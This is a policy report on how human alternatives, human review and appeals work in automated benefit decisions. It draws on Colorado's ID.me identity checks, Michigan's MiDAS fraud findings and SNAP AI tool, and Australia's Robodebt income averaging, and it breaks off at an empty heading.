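# Human alternatives and human review in automated government benefit decisions

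## Where a person can enter an automated benefit decision

Government agencies use software to help decide who receives unemployment insurance, disability support, childcare subsidies and other payments. An eligibility decision determines whether someone gets a benefit, how much they get, or whether payments stop or must be repaid. The software may make the whole decision or only part of it, such as checking an identity, comparing two sets of records or picking out claims for investigation. Agencies that automate usually promise that a person can step in when the result is wrong. How much this helps depends on when that person steps in and what they have the power to do.

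At the start of a claim, the claimant may be able to choose a human alternative, which means an official handles the case instead of the automated system. Later, the process may include human review, in which an official checks an automated output before it takes effect. Once the agency has decided, the claimant can appeal by asking the agency or an independent tribunal to reconsider the decision. A human fallback is a person who takes over when the automated system fails, makes an error or is challenged. It can be used at any stage but, unlike a human alternative, only after something has gone wrong.

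### One claim, from application to appeal

A person claiming unemployment benefits in Colorado applies through the state's website and proves her identity. The Colorado Department of Labor and Employment then checks whether she earned enough from all her employers over the past 18 months to qualify, and reviews why she lost her job. In *Frustrated Coloradans face delays in getting unemployment benefits, struggle to get answers*, a 2025 Denver Post report, Alvarado Gamez said that processing takes four to six weeks and that 225 eligibility points could come into a decision. Other states work in much the same order. In Boston 25 News' *DUA Director, State Labor Secy. takes Boston 25 inside system*, Massachusetts officials named identity, wages and the reason for unemployment as the main checkpoints, and said that staff ask the employer and the claimant for a rebuttal when their answers do not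 match.

A human alternative matters most at the identity check, before anyone has looked at the merits of the claim. The Oregon Employment Department lets claimants choose how to prove their identity, including by visiting a post office, and promises that the choice will not affect their eligibility. N.C. Division of Employment Security's *In-Person Identity Verification* lists a self-service check through ID.me (a private identity-verification company), a video chat with ID.me staff, and a visit to a post office. Maryland uses the post office as a fallback. Under the Maryland Department of Labor's *Help With Identity Verification and TrueID*, a claimant gets two attempts at the online check, and someone who fails while filing a claim then has seven days to register for an in-person check.

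Human review comes after the claim enters the system. In Colorado, mismatched information can trigger a fraud hold, and the department told CBS News that its staff must then confirm by hand that the claim is not fraudulent. The hold is an example of a flag, which is a mark an automated system puts on a case for investigation or other action. Lifting the hold is an override, a decision that departs from the automated output. The official formally acts before the department has decided whether the claim is fraudulent, but the output has already had its main effect on the claimant by stopping her money.

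Appeals leave it to the claimant to learn of the decision, understand it and contest it, so errors that nobody appeals go uncorrected. Penelope Eppling, a school nurse in Alvarado Gamez's article, found that her claim had been closed, asked for backdated payments, and learned that she would have to appeal. She appealed and never heard back. Jason Miller appealed after the department placed an "integrity hold" on his account, and he was still waiting when the article appeared.

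### What a reviewer has to check

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) counts a process as automated if it uses computation to determine outcomes or to "make or aid decisions". This definition covers both simple formulas and machine-learning models. How an official checks an output depends on which of the two produced it.

Some systems apply fixed rules written as software. For example, if the law sets a minimum level of past earnings, a program adds up the claimant's wages and refuses the claim when the total falls short. The same inputs always produce the same output. A reviewer therefore has to check whether the wages are right and complete, and whether the programmer coded the law correctly, including its exceptions. Rerunning the calculation tests only the arithmetic. A mistake in the code will also recur in every claim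 with similar facts, so a reviewer who finds one has reason to look for many other claims it affected.

Data matching compares records from different sources and flags where they conflict or coincide. The reviewer has to establish whether the records concern the same person and period, and whether the agency has interpreted the mismatch correctly. Melinda Jordan, a claimant whom The Colorado Sun (2021) interviewed, spent months trying to get past an identity check before she learned that she was blocked because someone had filed a fraudulent claim using her former spouse's identity and address. The claims were connected, but the connection was not evidence against her. A recent move, a change from a maiden to a married name, or a mistake in a credit report could also cause problems with identity checks. ID.me relied mainly on credit reports.

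A statistical risk score is a number or category that a model assigns to a case to show how likely an outcome is, such as error or fraud. Suppose that 30 of every 100 claims with the highest score involve an overpayment. The score can be an accurate summary of past cases even though the other 70 claimants received the right amount. An official who treats it as a finding of fraud therefore introduces a new error. No document in a claimant's file can show that a 30% score was correct for her, so the reviewer has to investigate the claim on its own evidence. It helps to know which features raised the score, since some may have an innocent explanation.

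Agencies can chain these methods. For example, a data match supplies one of the inputs to a model, the model scores the claim, and a fixed rule stops payment above a certain score. An official who sees only the last step has little chance of finding a fault in the data match.

### The Blueprint's principle

The Blueprint is the United States government's most detailed statement of what a human route should look like. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published it in October 2022, after a year of public consultation. It sets out five principles for automated systems that affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services, and it lists government benefits among those services. The fifth principle is "Human Alternatives, Consideration, and Fallback". The document is non-binding, creates no legally enforceable right and, according to its own disclaimer,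 is not government policy. Binding duties to involve a person have to come from other law. The text is now on an archived White House site.

The principle's provision for opting out is weaker than its provision for a human fallback. People should be able to opt out of an automated system in favour of a human alternative "where appropriate", which depends on what they can reasonably expect in the context, on broad accessibility and on the need to protect the public from especially harmful effects. That wording leaves an agency considerable room to decide that an opt-out is not appropriate. An agency that offers one should give people brief, clear notice of it and should not disadvantage those who use it. Oregon's promise about eligibility appears to meet this last condition. The fallback provision has no such qualifier, so people should have "timely human consideration and remedy" whenever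 the system fails or produces an error, or when they want to contest its effects on them.

### Colorado's smartphone requirement

The White House cites Colorado's unemployment system as an example of what goes wrong, because it required claimants to have a smartphone to verify their identity. According to the White House summary, "No alternative human option was readily available," and many people lost access to benefits as a result. Local reporting adds details that complicate this account.

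Criminals were using stolen identities to collect pandemic unemployment payments across the country, and the federal government required states to add anti-fraud technology if they wanted to distribute some of the pandemic aid. In April 2021 Colorado began requiring every claimant to pass an identity check run by ID.me. Claimants scanned their faces with a smartphone and uploaded photographs of their identity documents, and a facial recognition system compared the images. Anyone who failed could wait for a video interview with a company employee or contractor, whom ID.me called a "trusted referee". But CPR News (2021), the newsroom of Colorado Public Radio, found that the wait was often five hours or longer and that the interview required a computer with a webcam.

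The state also said that it offered in-person appointments to people without smartphones. Debra Troppman, who owned a flip phone, asked for an appointment and was told there were none. The Denver television station 9NEWS called the same line and got the same answer, according to its report *Without a smartphone, one woman hasn't been able to get her unemployment*. By then, Troppman had gone five weeks without a payment. The department promised more training for its call agents. In June 2021, more than a year before the Blueprint appeared, Colorado dropped the smartphone requirement and let claimants use a computer with a webcam instead (CPR News, 2021).

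Bill Baine's case shows most plainly that the trouble lay in reaching a person with the power to decide, rather than in that person's judgement. Baine, a 74-year-old former tractor driver, lived on ranchland with weak mobile reception and no wired internet. ID.me's software rejected the images of his face, and the estimated wait for an interview shown on his phone never changed. Staff on the state hotline said they had nothing to do with the problem, and the county workforce centre where a state agent had booked him an appointment did not know how to help. For CPR News' *No Internet, No Unemployment* (2021), a reporter went with him to a public library and lent him a laptop. After some hours a contractor appeared on the screen, looked at his driving licence, asked for some personal details and cleared him in about three minutes. His benefits resumed within days.

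State officials had a reasonable case for the system as a whole. They told The Colorado Sun that about 85% of users finished in five to 15 minutes without help, and that 98% of those who had their documents in order and waited for a referee succeeded. The second figure leaves out everyone who gave up in the queue or could not join it. Officials also believed the department had kept $502 million from going to fake accounts. Average weekly payouts fell from $176 million to about $110 million in the month after the rollout, and the department's senior economist named ID.me as the main cause. Nobody could say how much of the drop was prevented fraud and how much was genuine claimants being shut out.

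### The seven tests in a benefits office

The White House text sets seven tests for human consideration and fallback. The first is proportionality, which means that a system needs more staff and oversight the more it can affect someone's rights or income. For example, an office would assign far more people to a system that can stop payments than to one that sends appointment reminders.

An accessible route is easy to find and use. Agencies should test it with people who have trouble with the automated system, since they are the most likely to need it. Colorado's video interview was hard to access because it required a webcam and a good connection, and the people who needed it had often failed the first check for lack of the right device. A convenient route is not unreasonably burdensome compared with the automated one. In Colorado, the automated check took at most 15 minutes, while the wait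 for a video interview was several hours, although The Colorado Sun reported in May 2021 that new hiring had cut the wait to about two.

To apply the equitable test, an office would compare results and waiting times on the two routes and check whether underserved groups can reach a person. Distance matters, as Baine's case shows. Colorado officials rejected an ID.me proposal for in-person kiosks partly because it focused on urban areas and partly because of the price.

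What counts as timely depends on the system. Where a system can withhold wages or cause immediate financial penalties, the Blueprint says a person should be available immediately or, if possible, before the harm occurs. Unemployment benefit replaces wages, and claimants still have rent to pay, so the same standard seems right. To meet it, the office would have to finish its check within the payment cycle or keep paying while it checks.

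Human review is effective only if staff have the power to change the outcome. When an official decides that the system was wrong, someone has to enter the new decision in every part of the system, undo the consequences of the old one and guard against the same error in future. Lifting a fraud hold achieves little if the demand for repayment still goes out, or if the next overnight run restores the hold. One Colorado claimant told CBS News that state agents had apologised to her and said they had no training on ID.me and no access to its system. Even a successful identity check did not guarantee payment, because nearly 60 other fraud alerts could still block the account.

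Finally, the agency has to maintain the route for as long as the automated system runs. Colorado's record since 2021 is mixed. Claimants who prefer to prove their identity in person can now do so at a post office. For other problems, the Colorado Department of Labor and Employment's *Unemployment Self-Help Options and Lobby Scheduling* describes a single office in Denver, which has been open by appointment only since February 2024 and is limited to 40 appointments a day. Alvarado Gamez reported that the state was receiving 2,000 to 4,000 new claims a week. Staff at the office cannot help with a claim that is under investigation for fraud. The director of the unemployment division conceded in 2025 that people who phoned and wanted a human got a virtual assistant that could tell them little.

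### Automation bias

A benefits office could pass all seven tests and still leave errors uncorrected, because the official reviewing a case may follow the automated output even when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. This tendency, called automation bias, is a failure of judgement. If there is no reviewer, or the reviewer cannot change the result, the institution has failed, and officials cannot fix that by taking more care.

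The idea came from research on aircraft cockpits. Airlines and regulators had automated more of flying to reduce human error, and psychologists began to ask whether the new aids caused errors too. In *Automation*, her final report to NASA's Ames Research Center on work with Kathleen Mosier, Skitka distinguished two types. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the aid failed to detect it. They make a commission error when they follow the aid's instruction without checking it or despite contrary information. A benefits official would make an omission error by overlooking an underpayment because no alert appeared, and a commission error by confirming a fraud flag that a payslip in the file disproves.

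An automated aid can improve people's average result and still make them worse at catching its mistakes, as Skitka's first experiment showed. In it, 80 students carried out simulated flight tasks, some with an aid and some without. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students who had the aid knew that it was fallible and that their other instruments were always accurate. They still missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 among students without the aid, and followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Their overall score was nevertheless higher, at about 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84. They also underestimated the aid, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Students tracking a moving target have little in common with caseworkers reading a file,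 so separate experiments are needed to find out how far officials defer to a benefits algorithm.

The White House remedy is regular training for everyone who works with automated outputs and continuing assessment of how well the human part of the process performs. Training alone looks like a weak safeguard. The review article *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it, though they might still reduce it. Agencies therefore have to rely heavily on assessment, and the most readily available measure for most of them is the override rate, the share of automated outputs that officials change.

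### What an override rate can and cannot show

Suppose an office processes 10,000 automated outputs, of which 500 are wrong, and officials review every output. They recognise 100 of the errors (20%) and correct 90 of those (90%), so 410 errors remain. They also mistakenly overturn about 48 of the 9,500 correct outputs. In total, they override about 138 outputs, or about 1.4%.

Now suppose a second office has the same number of outputs, but only 100 of them are wrong. Its officials correct 90 of the errors and, like those in the first office, make 48 mistaken overrides.

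| | First office | Second office |
|---|---|---|
| Automated outputs | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong outputs | 500 | 100 |
| Errors corrected | 90 | 90 |
| Errors missed | 410 | 10 |
| Correct outputs overturned | 48 | 48 |
| Override rate | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Share of errors corrected | 18% | 90% |

Review in the second office works well, and in the first it lets more than four errors in five go through. The override rate is the same in both. These numbers are invented, but the difficulty is general. Write *e* for the share of outputs that are wrong, *r* for the share of errors that officials recognise, *c* for the share of recognised errors that they manage to correct, and *f* for the share of correct outputs that they overturn. Then:

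override rate = *e* × *r* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

One known figure is not enough to work out four unknown ones. A low rate may mean that the software is accurate, that officials defer to it, or that they see the errors and cannot change them. If two of the numbers in the first office were swapped, so that officials recognised 90% of the 500 errors but managed to correct only 20% of those, the result would again be 90 corrections and 410 errors left. Training these officials against automation bias would waste money, because their judgement is good and the problem is that they have too little power.

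Auditing the overrides would not help either, since 90 of the 138 were justified in both offices. The offices differ in the 9,862 outputs that officials left alone, of which about 4.2% are wrong in the first office and 0.1% in the second. An agency that drew 500 of these at random and had someone investigate each claim afresh could expect to find about 21 errors in the first office and one or none in the second. The investigator should not see the automated output beforehand, because they may then show the same deference that the audit is meant to measure.

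## Michigan: unemployment fraud findings with and without a reviewer

Michigan carried out something close to this kind of audit, but only after the harm had occurred and only for cases that had ended in a finding of fraud. From October 2013 to August 2015, its Unemployment Insurance Agency used software called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide whether people had obtained benefits dishonestly. The software made some of the findings alone, and staff took part in others. The agency later reviewed both groups and published the share of each that it reversed.

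### From a mismatch to a seized tax refund

In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described MiDAS in 2020 as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". The system ran on "logic trees", fixed rules that the agency supplied and a contractor coded. The process usually began when an employer's records conflicted with what the claimant had reported. Such a conflict could be innocent. Northern Express reported that a claimant named Martin, whose part-time job paid her every two weeks, halved each payment to get a weekly figure. Her employer reported her actual pay for each week, so the figures did not match.

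The software then sent a questionnaire. Claimants who had chosen electronic correspondence had 10 days to respond, and those who used paper had 14. Electronic questionnaires went to claimants' online accounts, with an email telling them to check. Many people had little reason to check their accounts because their claims were no longer active. MiDAS worked through cases as old as 2007, according to Government Technology, and all five plaintiffs in the *Cahoo* case had stopped receiving benefits before the agency accused them. The questionnaire did not state the facts behind the suspicion or warn that the agency would treat a failure to respond as fraud.

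If the claimant did not reply in time, she was found to have knowingly misled the agency. If she did reply, certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even when she indicated that she had not meant to give false information. The software could not assess intent, which is what separates fraud from a mistake.

MiDAS usually made its findings at night and issued the notices automatically. Claimants received a notice explaining the supposed overpayment, another with the same title and form number accusing them of deception, and a demand for repayment plus a penalty of two to four times the amount. Patti Jo Cahoo, whose former employer said she had quit voluntarily, was billed for $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty. She had not answered the questionnaire, and she later admitted deleting some of the agency's emails.

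The claimant had 30 days to appeal. After that, MiDAS sent a demand for payment with interest. If she did not pay, it sent requests to the federal and state tax authorities to intercept her refunds, and if the refunds did not cover the debt, the agency took money from her wages. The notices did not mention that someone with a good reason could appeal late, and many people learned of the finding only after the deadline. The agency collected $5,983.71 from Kristen Mendyk, who had moved and said she did not learn of the findings until 2017.

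### Staff who applied the same rules

Employees could carry out every stage of this process except generating the questionnaire. But an employee who decided a case used the same logic trees as the software, so an unanswered questionnaire led to a fraud finding either way. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan concluded that the rules had compelled the results in the plaintiffs' cases, whether an employee or the software applied them.

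Michelle Davison's case shows how little human involvement could add. Her file has employees' names beside every step but one. The agency sent her questionnaire to an address she believed she had already left, and a notice it mailed there in October 2014 came back as undeliverable. She phoned in December with her new address, but nobody resent the questionnaire, and the agency issued another fraud finding in January 2015. Davison said she first heard of it when the tax authorities intercepted her refund. She appealed late and won in May 2017. The returned letter gave staff good reason to doubt that her silence meant anything, but the record does not establish whether they overlooked it or the rules prevented them from acting on it.

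It is also hard to tell what counts as human involvement. An agency witness testified that an examiner had made the findings against Mendyk. But the system's log labeled the closing steps "batch", its term for automatic processing. Those steps took a few seconds and happened between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. For another plaintiff, Hyon Pak, an employee typed Pak's old handwritten answers into the system and opened the fraud issues, and the software closed them about four hours later.

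CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm that advised the agency, had instead proposed that the software recommend a decision and an examiner review it. An examiner who disagreed would need a manager's approval. A person would have reviewed every case, but agreeing with the software would have been easier than overruling it. CSG also wanted the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because the consequences seemed too punitive, though that reluctance may have been one of the few safeguards claimants had.

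### The re-examination

The agency stopped issuing automated fraud findings in August 2015 and, with the U.S. Department of Labor, began reviewing earlier ones. The first results covered 22,427 findings made by software alone. Of these, 20,965 (93%) turned out not to be fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The agency had just reassigned its director when Michigan Public (2017) reported the figures.

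The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency published the final figures in August 2017 in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*. They cover 62,784 cases in which the claimant had not appealed.

| | Software alone | Referred to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings re-examined | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Share reversed | 85% | 44% |
| Approximate number reversed | 34,200 | 9,900 |

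The drop from 93% to 85% suggests that the first batch was not typical. If those 22,427 cases are among the 40,195, the agency reversed only about 74% of the remainder. The sizes of the two groups also changed without explanation, so the percentages are less exact than they look. In May 2017 the agency reported about 28,000 cases with some staff involvement, more than 5,000 above the August figure.

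Claimants could still owe money after a fraud finding was reversed. In most of the reversed cases, the agency said, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The re-examination therefore measures how often the agency was wrong about fraud, not how often it was wrong about overpayment.

### What the 85% and the 44% can show

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reversed about 9,900 fraud findings that had gone through an investigator, so sending a case to one did not make the finding reliable. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), which gives the agency's interim results, helps explain why. The agency reported that it had reviewed 14,454 cases with staff involvement and reversed 6,872 of them. In 72% of the reversals, the original finding rested on income averaging, which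 means spreading a quarter's wages evenly over its weeks and treating the result as the claimant's actual weekly earnings. Khadija Cole's notice, for example, listed her earnings as exactly $733.45 every week for about three months. The Department of Labor later disallowed income averaging.

An investigator who applied the averaging rule carefully would have repeated the error. The fault lay mainly in the policy, and an investigator would have needed the authority to reject the rule or the time to get weekly figures from employers to avoid it. Another 15% of the reversals depended on information that the agency obtained only by contacting the claimant again, and 7.5% on information that arrived after the decision. A closer look at the existing file seems likely to have been enough only in the 5% of reversals where there had been no overpayment, and the agency did not say what those files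 contained.

The gap between 85% and 44% may not reflect the benefit of human review, because cases were not assigned to investigators at random. The referred cases may have looked more suspicious from the start, and so included more real fraud. They also involved contact with the claimant, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), whereas many of the software's findings rested on the claimant's failure to respond. The improvement could have come from hearing the claimant's side, with the official's judgement adding little. Appeals may also have distorted the comparison, because the agency left out 4,955 cases that claimants had already resolved on appeal and did not say how many came from each group.

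The re-examination also covered only findings of fraud, so it left out every case in which staff had cleared the claimant. Suppose that 100 flags reach investigators and 85 are wrong. The investigators confirm the 15 correct flags and dismiss 73 of the wrong ones. That leaves 12 wrong findings out of 27, or 44%, even though they caught 86% of the errors. Now suppose that only 44 of the 100 flags are wrong and the investigators confirm all 100. A re-examination would again put the error rate at 44%, but the investigators would have caught no errors. Michigan would have needed to count the dismissed flags to know which example was closer to the truth.

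### More than eight years to a settlement

Appeals corrected few of these findings. The 4,955 cases resolved on appeal were about 7% of the fraud cases the agency counted for the period. The backlog of cases waiting for a judge peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

In December 2014, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910. He protested on time through the agency's website. The protest went to the state's hearing office, which sent it back to the agency. In June 2015, with the protest still undecided, the agency intercepted his tax refund. It then looked at what he had submitted, declared its findings void in September, and later returned the money. This account comes from the Michigan Supreme Court's 2022 ruling in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*,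 a class action that he and others brought.

That ruling held that people could seek damages from the state for violations of their right to due process, which here meant proper notice and a chance to be heard before the state took their property. In an earlier ruling, in 2019, the court had limited the class to people from whom the state first collected money on or after March 9, 2015, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action* (2022). The parties agreed to settle for $20 million in October 2022. A judge gave final approval in January 2024, and payments were due in the following weeks, about eight and a half years after the last automated finding.

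The class had about 3,200 members, according to Bridge Michigan (2024), so the $20 million settlement averages about $6,250 each before legal fees. Their lawyer said every member would receive more than they had lost. But the agency's errors had led to false accusations against about 40,000 people, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023). Most of them got at best a corrected record and a refund. The agency said in August 2017 that it was refunding $20.8 million, and a month earlier the state had dropped criminal charges against 186 people, according to WXYZ's *Michigan reverses 70 percent of fraud cases, to refund $21M*.

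Federal litigation produced quicker reform but less compensation. In *Zynda v. Arwood*, the state agreed in early 2017 to review the automated findings and suspend collection. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.*, the plaintiffs sought damages from officials and contractors, but the district court refused to let them sue as a class. In 2023 the federal appeals court granted immunity to the last two agency supervisors in the suit. It reasoned that the state had offered the four remaining plaintiffs notices and several levels of appeal before taking any money, and that no precedent clearly made those procedures unlawful. The court did not decide whether the forms themselves violated due process.

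Michigan has since banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer. A person must now take part in each finding, as already happened in the 22,589 cases referred to an investigator.

### An AI tool for food assistance

Another Michigan agency now uses software to look for payment errors, this time before it pays benefits. The Michigan Department of Health and Human Services runs the state's part of the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the federal food benefit, which had more than 1.4 million participants in Michigan in July 2025. In March 2026 the department's chief operating officer, David Knezek, told a state Senate subcommittee about an AI tool that reads cases before payment. News From The States' *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) described the tool as a way for the department to review more cases.

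Knezek said that the department had completed 17,500 of these reads in three months, far more than a person or a team could manage in a year. According to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments*, he said the tool had caught more than $150,000 in "potential payment errors" in about 1,500 reads. That is about $100 per read. These figures show how much the tool has processed and flagged, but judging its accuracy would also require knowing how many of the potential errors staff confirmed, how many real errors the tool missed, and whether the corrections raised or lowered people's benefits.

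The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Michigan, a civil rights organisation, asked the department for records in July 2026. In its letter, the ACLU of Michigan (2026) objected that the department had begun using AI on essential benefits with little public discussion beforehand. Its staff attorney Phil Mayer wanted evidence that the tool works, and asked whether it makes more mistakes on complicated applications or those from people who speak English as a second language. He also asked whether the state had gone through the federal approval process. He worried more broadly that the state now has a financial reason to deny benefits in error.

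### What the federal penalty rewards

The financial reason is the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending law of July 2025. The federal government normally pays for SNAP benefits, but the act requires states with payment error rates above 6% to cover up to 15% of the cost. Michigan's rate was nearly 10% last year. Congress delayed the charge by up to two years for states with particularly high rates, which the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food Assistance* criticises as unfair to states with better accuracy.

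Much depends on what counts as an error. Federal quality control has traditionally calculated the payment error rate from households that receive benefits, adding overpayments and underpayments together, and has tracked wrongful denials in a separate measure. If the penalty follows that practice, the most harmful mistake does not affect it. Take a household that is entitled to $300 a month:

| What the state does | Error in the payment rate | Monthly loss to the household |
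|---|---|---|
| Pays $400 | $100 | None |
| Pays $200 | $100 | $100 |
| Wrongly refuses the claim | $0 | $300 |

A reviewer who wants to lower the rate therefore has reason to look for overpayments and underpayments, but not for people the office wrongly turned away. The incentive is strongest in doubtful cases. If a reviewer thinks there is an 80% chance that a household qualifies for a $300 benefit, approving the claim adds an expected $60 to the state's errors (20% of $300). Refusing it adds nothing, although the household loses an expected $240. Even a reviewer who doesn't want to deny anyone could be pushed toward refusal if managers questioned every approval that turned out wrong and never asked about refusals.

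A tool that reads cases before payment can reinforce this. A refused claim has no payment to check, so the tool would miss a wrongful refusal unless the department also ran it on refused claims. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families* similarly argues that SNAP as a whole can be technically accurate and still fail to reach people who need food.

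### What other states are buying

The penalty has created a market for software to help states avoid it. The software company SAS sells a product that calculates a state's error rate and looks for ways to reduce errors and fraud. A SAS employee said he had spent three months visiting dozens of states and that such tools had gone from a "nice-to-have" to a "must-have". SAS has a commercial interest in that claim, but independent reporting also describes growing demand. In New York City, officials use AI to find mismatches in calculations before a worker processes the case, according to a report carried by ArcaMax.

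Other tools leave more of the work to staff. Government Executive (2026) described one that answers a caseworker's questions about policy, such as how a change in income affects a client's benefits, and cites its sources. The caseworker still makes the decision. Such a tool could help with denials as well as overpayments, provided the caseworker thinks to ask and checks the cited rule. StateScoop's *States are trying to reduce SNAP error rates* reports that the non-profit Code for America is helping some states lower their error rates through changes to technology and procedures. A Code for America director said that the new law was putting much more strain on staff, which matters because reviewers with less time are less likely to catch the software's mistakes.

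There is little public evidence of testing. According to Marketplace, states are spending millions of dollars on untested systems, and advocates quoted in Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) said there was little sign of safeguards. Michigan already knows how to run a basic test, because its unemployment agency re-examined old decisions one by one in 2016 and 2017. The health department could do the same with a random sample of food assistance cases before relying on the tool any further. The sample should include refused applications, because neither the tool nor the federal penalty gives anyone much reason to check them.

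## Robodebt: debts raised without the former manual check

Income averaging, which led to most of the staff-handled fraud findings that Michigan reversed, did far more damage in Australia. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through its Centrelink program, used averaged tax data to demand money from hundreds of thousands of current and former recipients. The scheme, known as Robodebt, began in 2015 and ended after a court found it unlawful in late 2019. The overpayments it claimed were often false, whereas most people whose fraud findings Michigan reversed had still been overpaid.

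### What an officer used to do

Since 2004, the department had compared the earnings recipients declared with those employers reported to the tax office. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by the Acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, describes what happened when the two differed. An officer first sent the recipient a legal notice asking for payslips. If the recipient didn't reply or the reply was inadequate, the officer used the department's legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. These records showed earnings for each fortnight, which mattered because Centrelink tests income fortnightly, while tax data normally gives a yearly total.

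The officer raised a debt if the fortnightly figures showed an overpayment. The department's guidelines allowed averaging only after the officer had tried "every possible means" of finding the actual income. Officers could also clear up mismatches that came from the records. For example, an officer who searched business numbers might find that a recipient had declared the right income under a different name for the same employer.

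The department removed these steps in two stages.

| | Before July 2015 | July 2015 to June 2016 | From July 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First contact | Officer asks for payslips | Letter asks the recipient to phone | Automatic letter asks the recipient to go online |
| If the recipient supplies no figures | Officer asks the employer | Officer averages the tax data | Software averages the tax data |
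| Who calculates the debt | Officer | Officer | Software |
| Number of cases | About 20,000 a year | 100,000 | 783,000 planned for the first year |

In the middle stage, a person still handled every case but no longer had to find out what the recipient had earned. That duty had provided the old protection, and the department dropped it a year before the software took over. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *AIAL OCI Speech and Paper* likewise identifies a change in the quality of information the department was willing to base a decision on.

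Recipients now had to find the evidence themselves, sometimes for jobs they had left six years earlier, and could not make an employer answer. If they did not respond to the letter or a reminder, the software averaged the tax data and issued a debt notice without an officer looking at the case. Officers did look at cases where the software would not accept the figures a recipient had entered, so human review tested recipients' evidence but not the averaging.

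### How averaging creates a false debt

For example, someone might earn A$26,000 in the first half of the financial year and then lose her job. She claims benefits for the second half, correctly reports no earnings, and receives the full payment. She earned A$2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, but averaging assigns her A$1,000 in all 26.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100. An income of A$1,000 would reduce it by A$450, to A$50. The software therefore calculates an overpayment of A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights she claimed, or A$5,850 in total. If she never answers the letter, it also adds a 10% recovery fee, and she receives a bill for A$6,435 even though she owes nothing.

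This exact error depends on the dates in the tax record. The software spread earnings over the period the employer reported, so correct dates would have put all her income in the first half of the year. But employers sometimes reported the wrong dates. A complainant whom Glenn calls Ms H had left a job in November 2010, but the tax record showed her working there for the whole financial year. The software billed her A$5,874.53, although the department's own files showed that it had confirmed with the employer in December 2010 that she had left.

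Even with correct employment dates, averaging can misstate the income of someone whose earnings vary within a job. Mr S, a casual security guard, said he had claimed benefits only for periods when he had no shifts. Averaging attributed income to him in those periods and produced a debt of A$3,777.43, which the department later reduced to zero. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report on averaging for the public inquiry into Robodebt, writes on Austaxpolicy that students were especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

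Averaging can also make a debt too small if the person claimed benefits during her best-paid fortnights. The department told Glenn that it had not modelled how often either error occurred. But it knew of the problem, because its own guidelines warned that averaging could give the wrong result for people who worked part of a year or had uneven incomes.

### Reaching someone who could correct a debt

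The first letter went to an online account or the recipient's last known address. Until 20 January 2017, it left out the number of the compliance helpline, whose staff knew the system. The letter did not explain averaging when it asked people to "confirm" their income. Mr S confirmed his yearly total because it was correct, and the software then averaged it.

The online portal was no clearer. Moynihan's *Robodebt* describes a long legal page with a "Next" button at the bottom. Text at the end explained that clicking the button meant admitting the overpayment and agreeing to repay, but many people clicked without reading that far. Ms D had payslips, a diary of her hours and her tax return, but could not work out how to enter her fortnightly earnings. She asked online for a reassessment and said she got a text message at 2 a.m. saying the decision stood. She then handed in her payslips at a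 Centrelink office and asked again. A specialist cut the debt from A$2,203.24 to A$332.21.

People who phoned the general Centrelink lines faced long waits, and staff often sent them back to the portal. Many of the files Glenn examined contained an instruction to do this. Mr R told an officer that he did not know how to use the system and asked for an appointment. The officer told him he could not have one and that staff would direct him to a computer if he came in. A week later he gave his earnings over the phone to someone who could enter them, and the debt disappeared.

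People also had trouble providing evidence of their income. Some staff insisted on payslips and refused bank statements, although the department had always accepted bank statements when nothing better was available. Payslips could be hard to get because some employers had closed. The tax office required people with simple affairs to keep records for only two years, and the department had said six months on its website.

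Debt collectors could get involved while a debt was still in dispute. One demanded immediate payment from Ms H while she was still trying to prove when she had left her job. Another pursued Ms B even though the department had agreed to reassess her case.

In six of the complaints that Glenn investigated, debts totalling about A$20,600 fell to about A$1,700 once a trained officer looked at the evidence. People who complain to an ombudsman are not typical, so these cases do not give an error rate for the scheme.

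The department made that easier in February 2017 by allowing 28 days to respond, letting people enter figures from bank statements, and sending a case to an officer if the recipient disputed any part of the assessment. But it still averaged the tax data when people did not respond. The Australian Government's response to the inquiry lists 220,439 reviews before 2017 and 928,751 under the two programs that followed, about 81% of the total.

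### Staff who saw the errors

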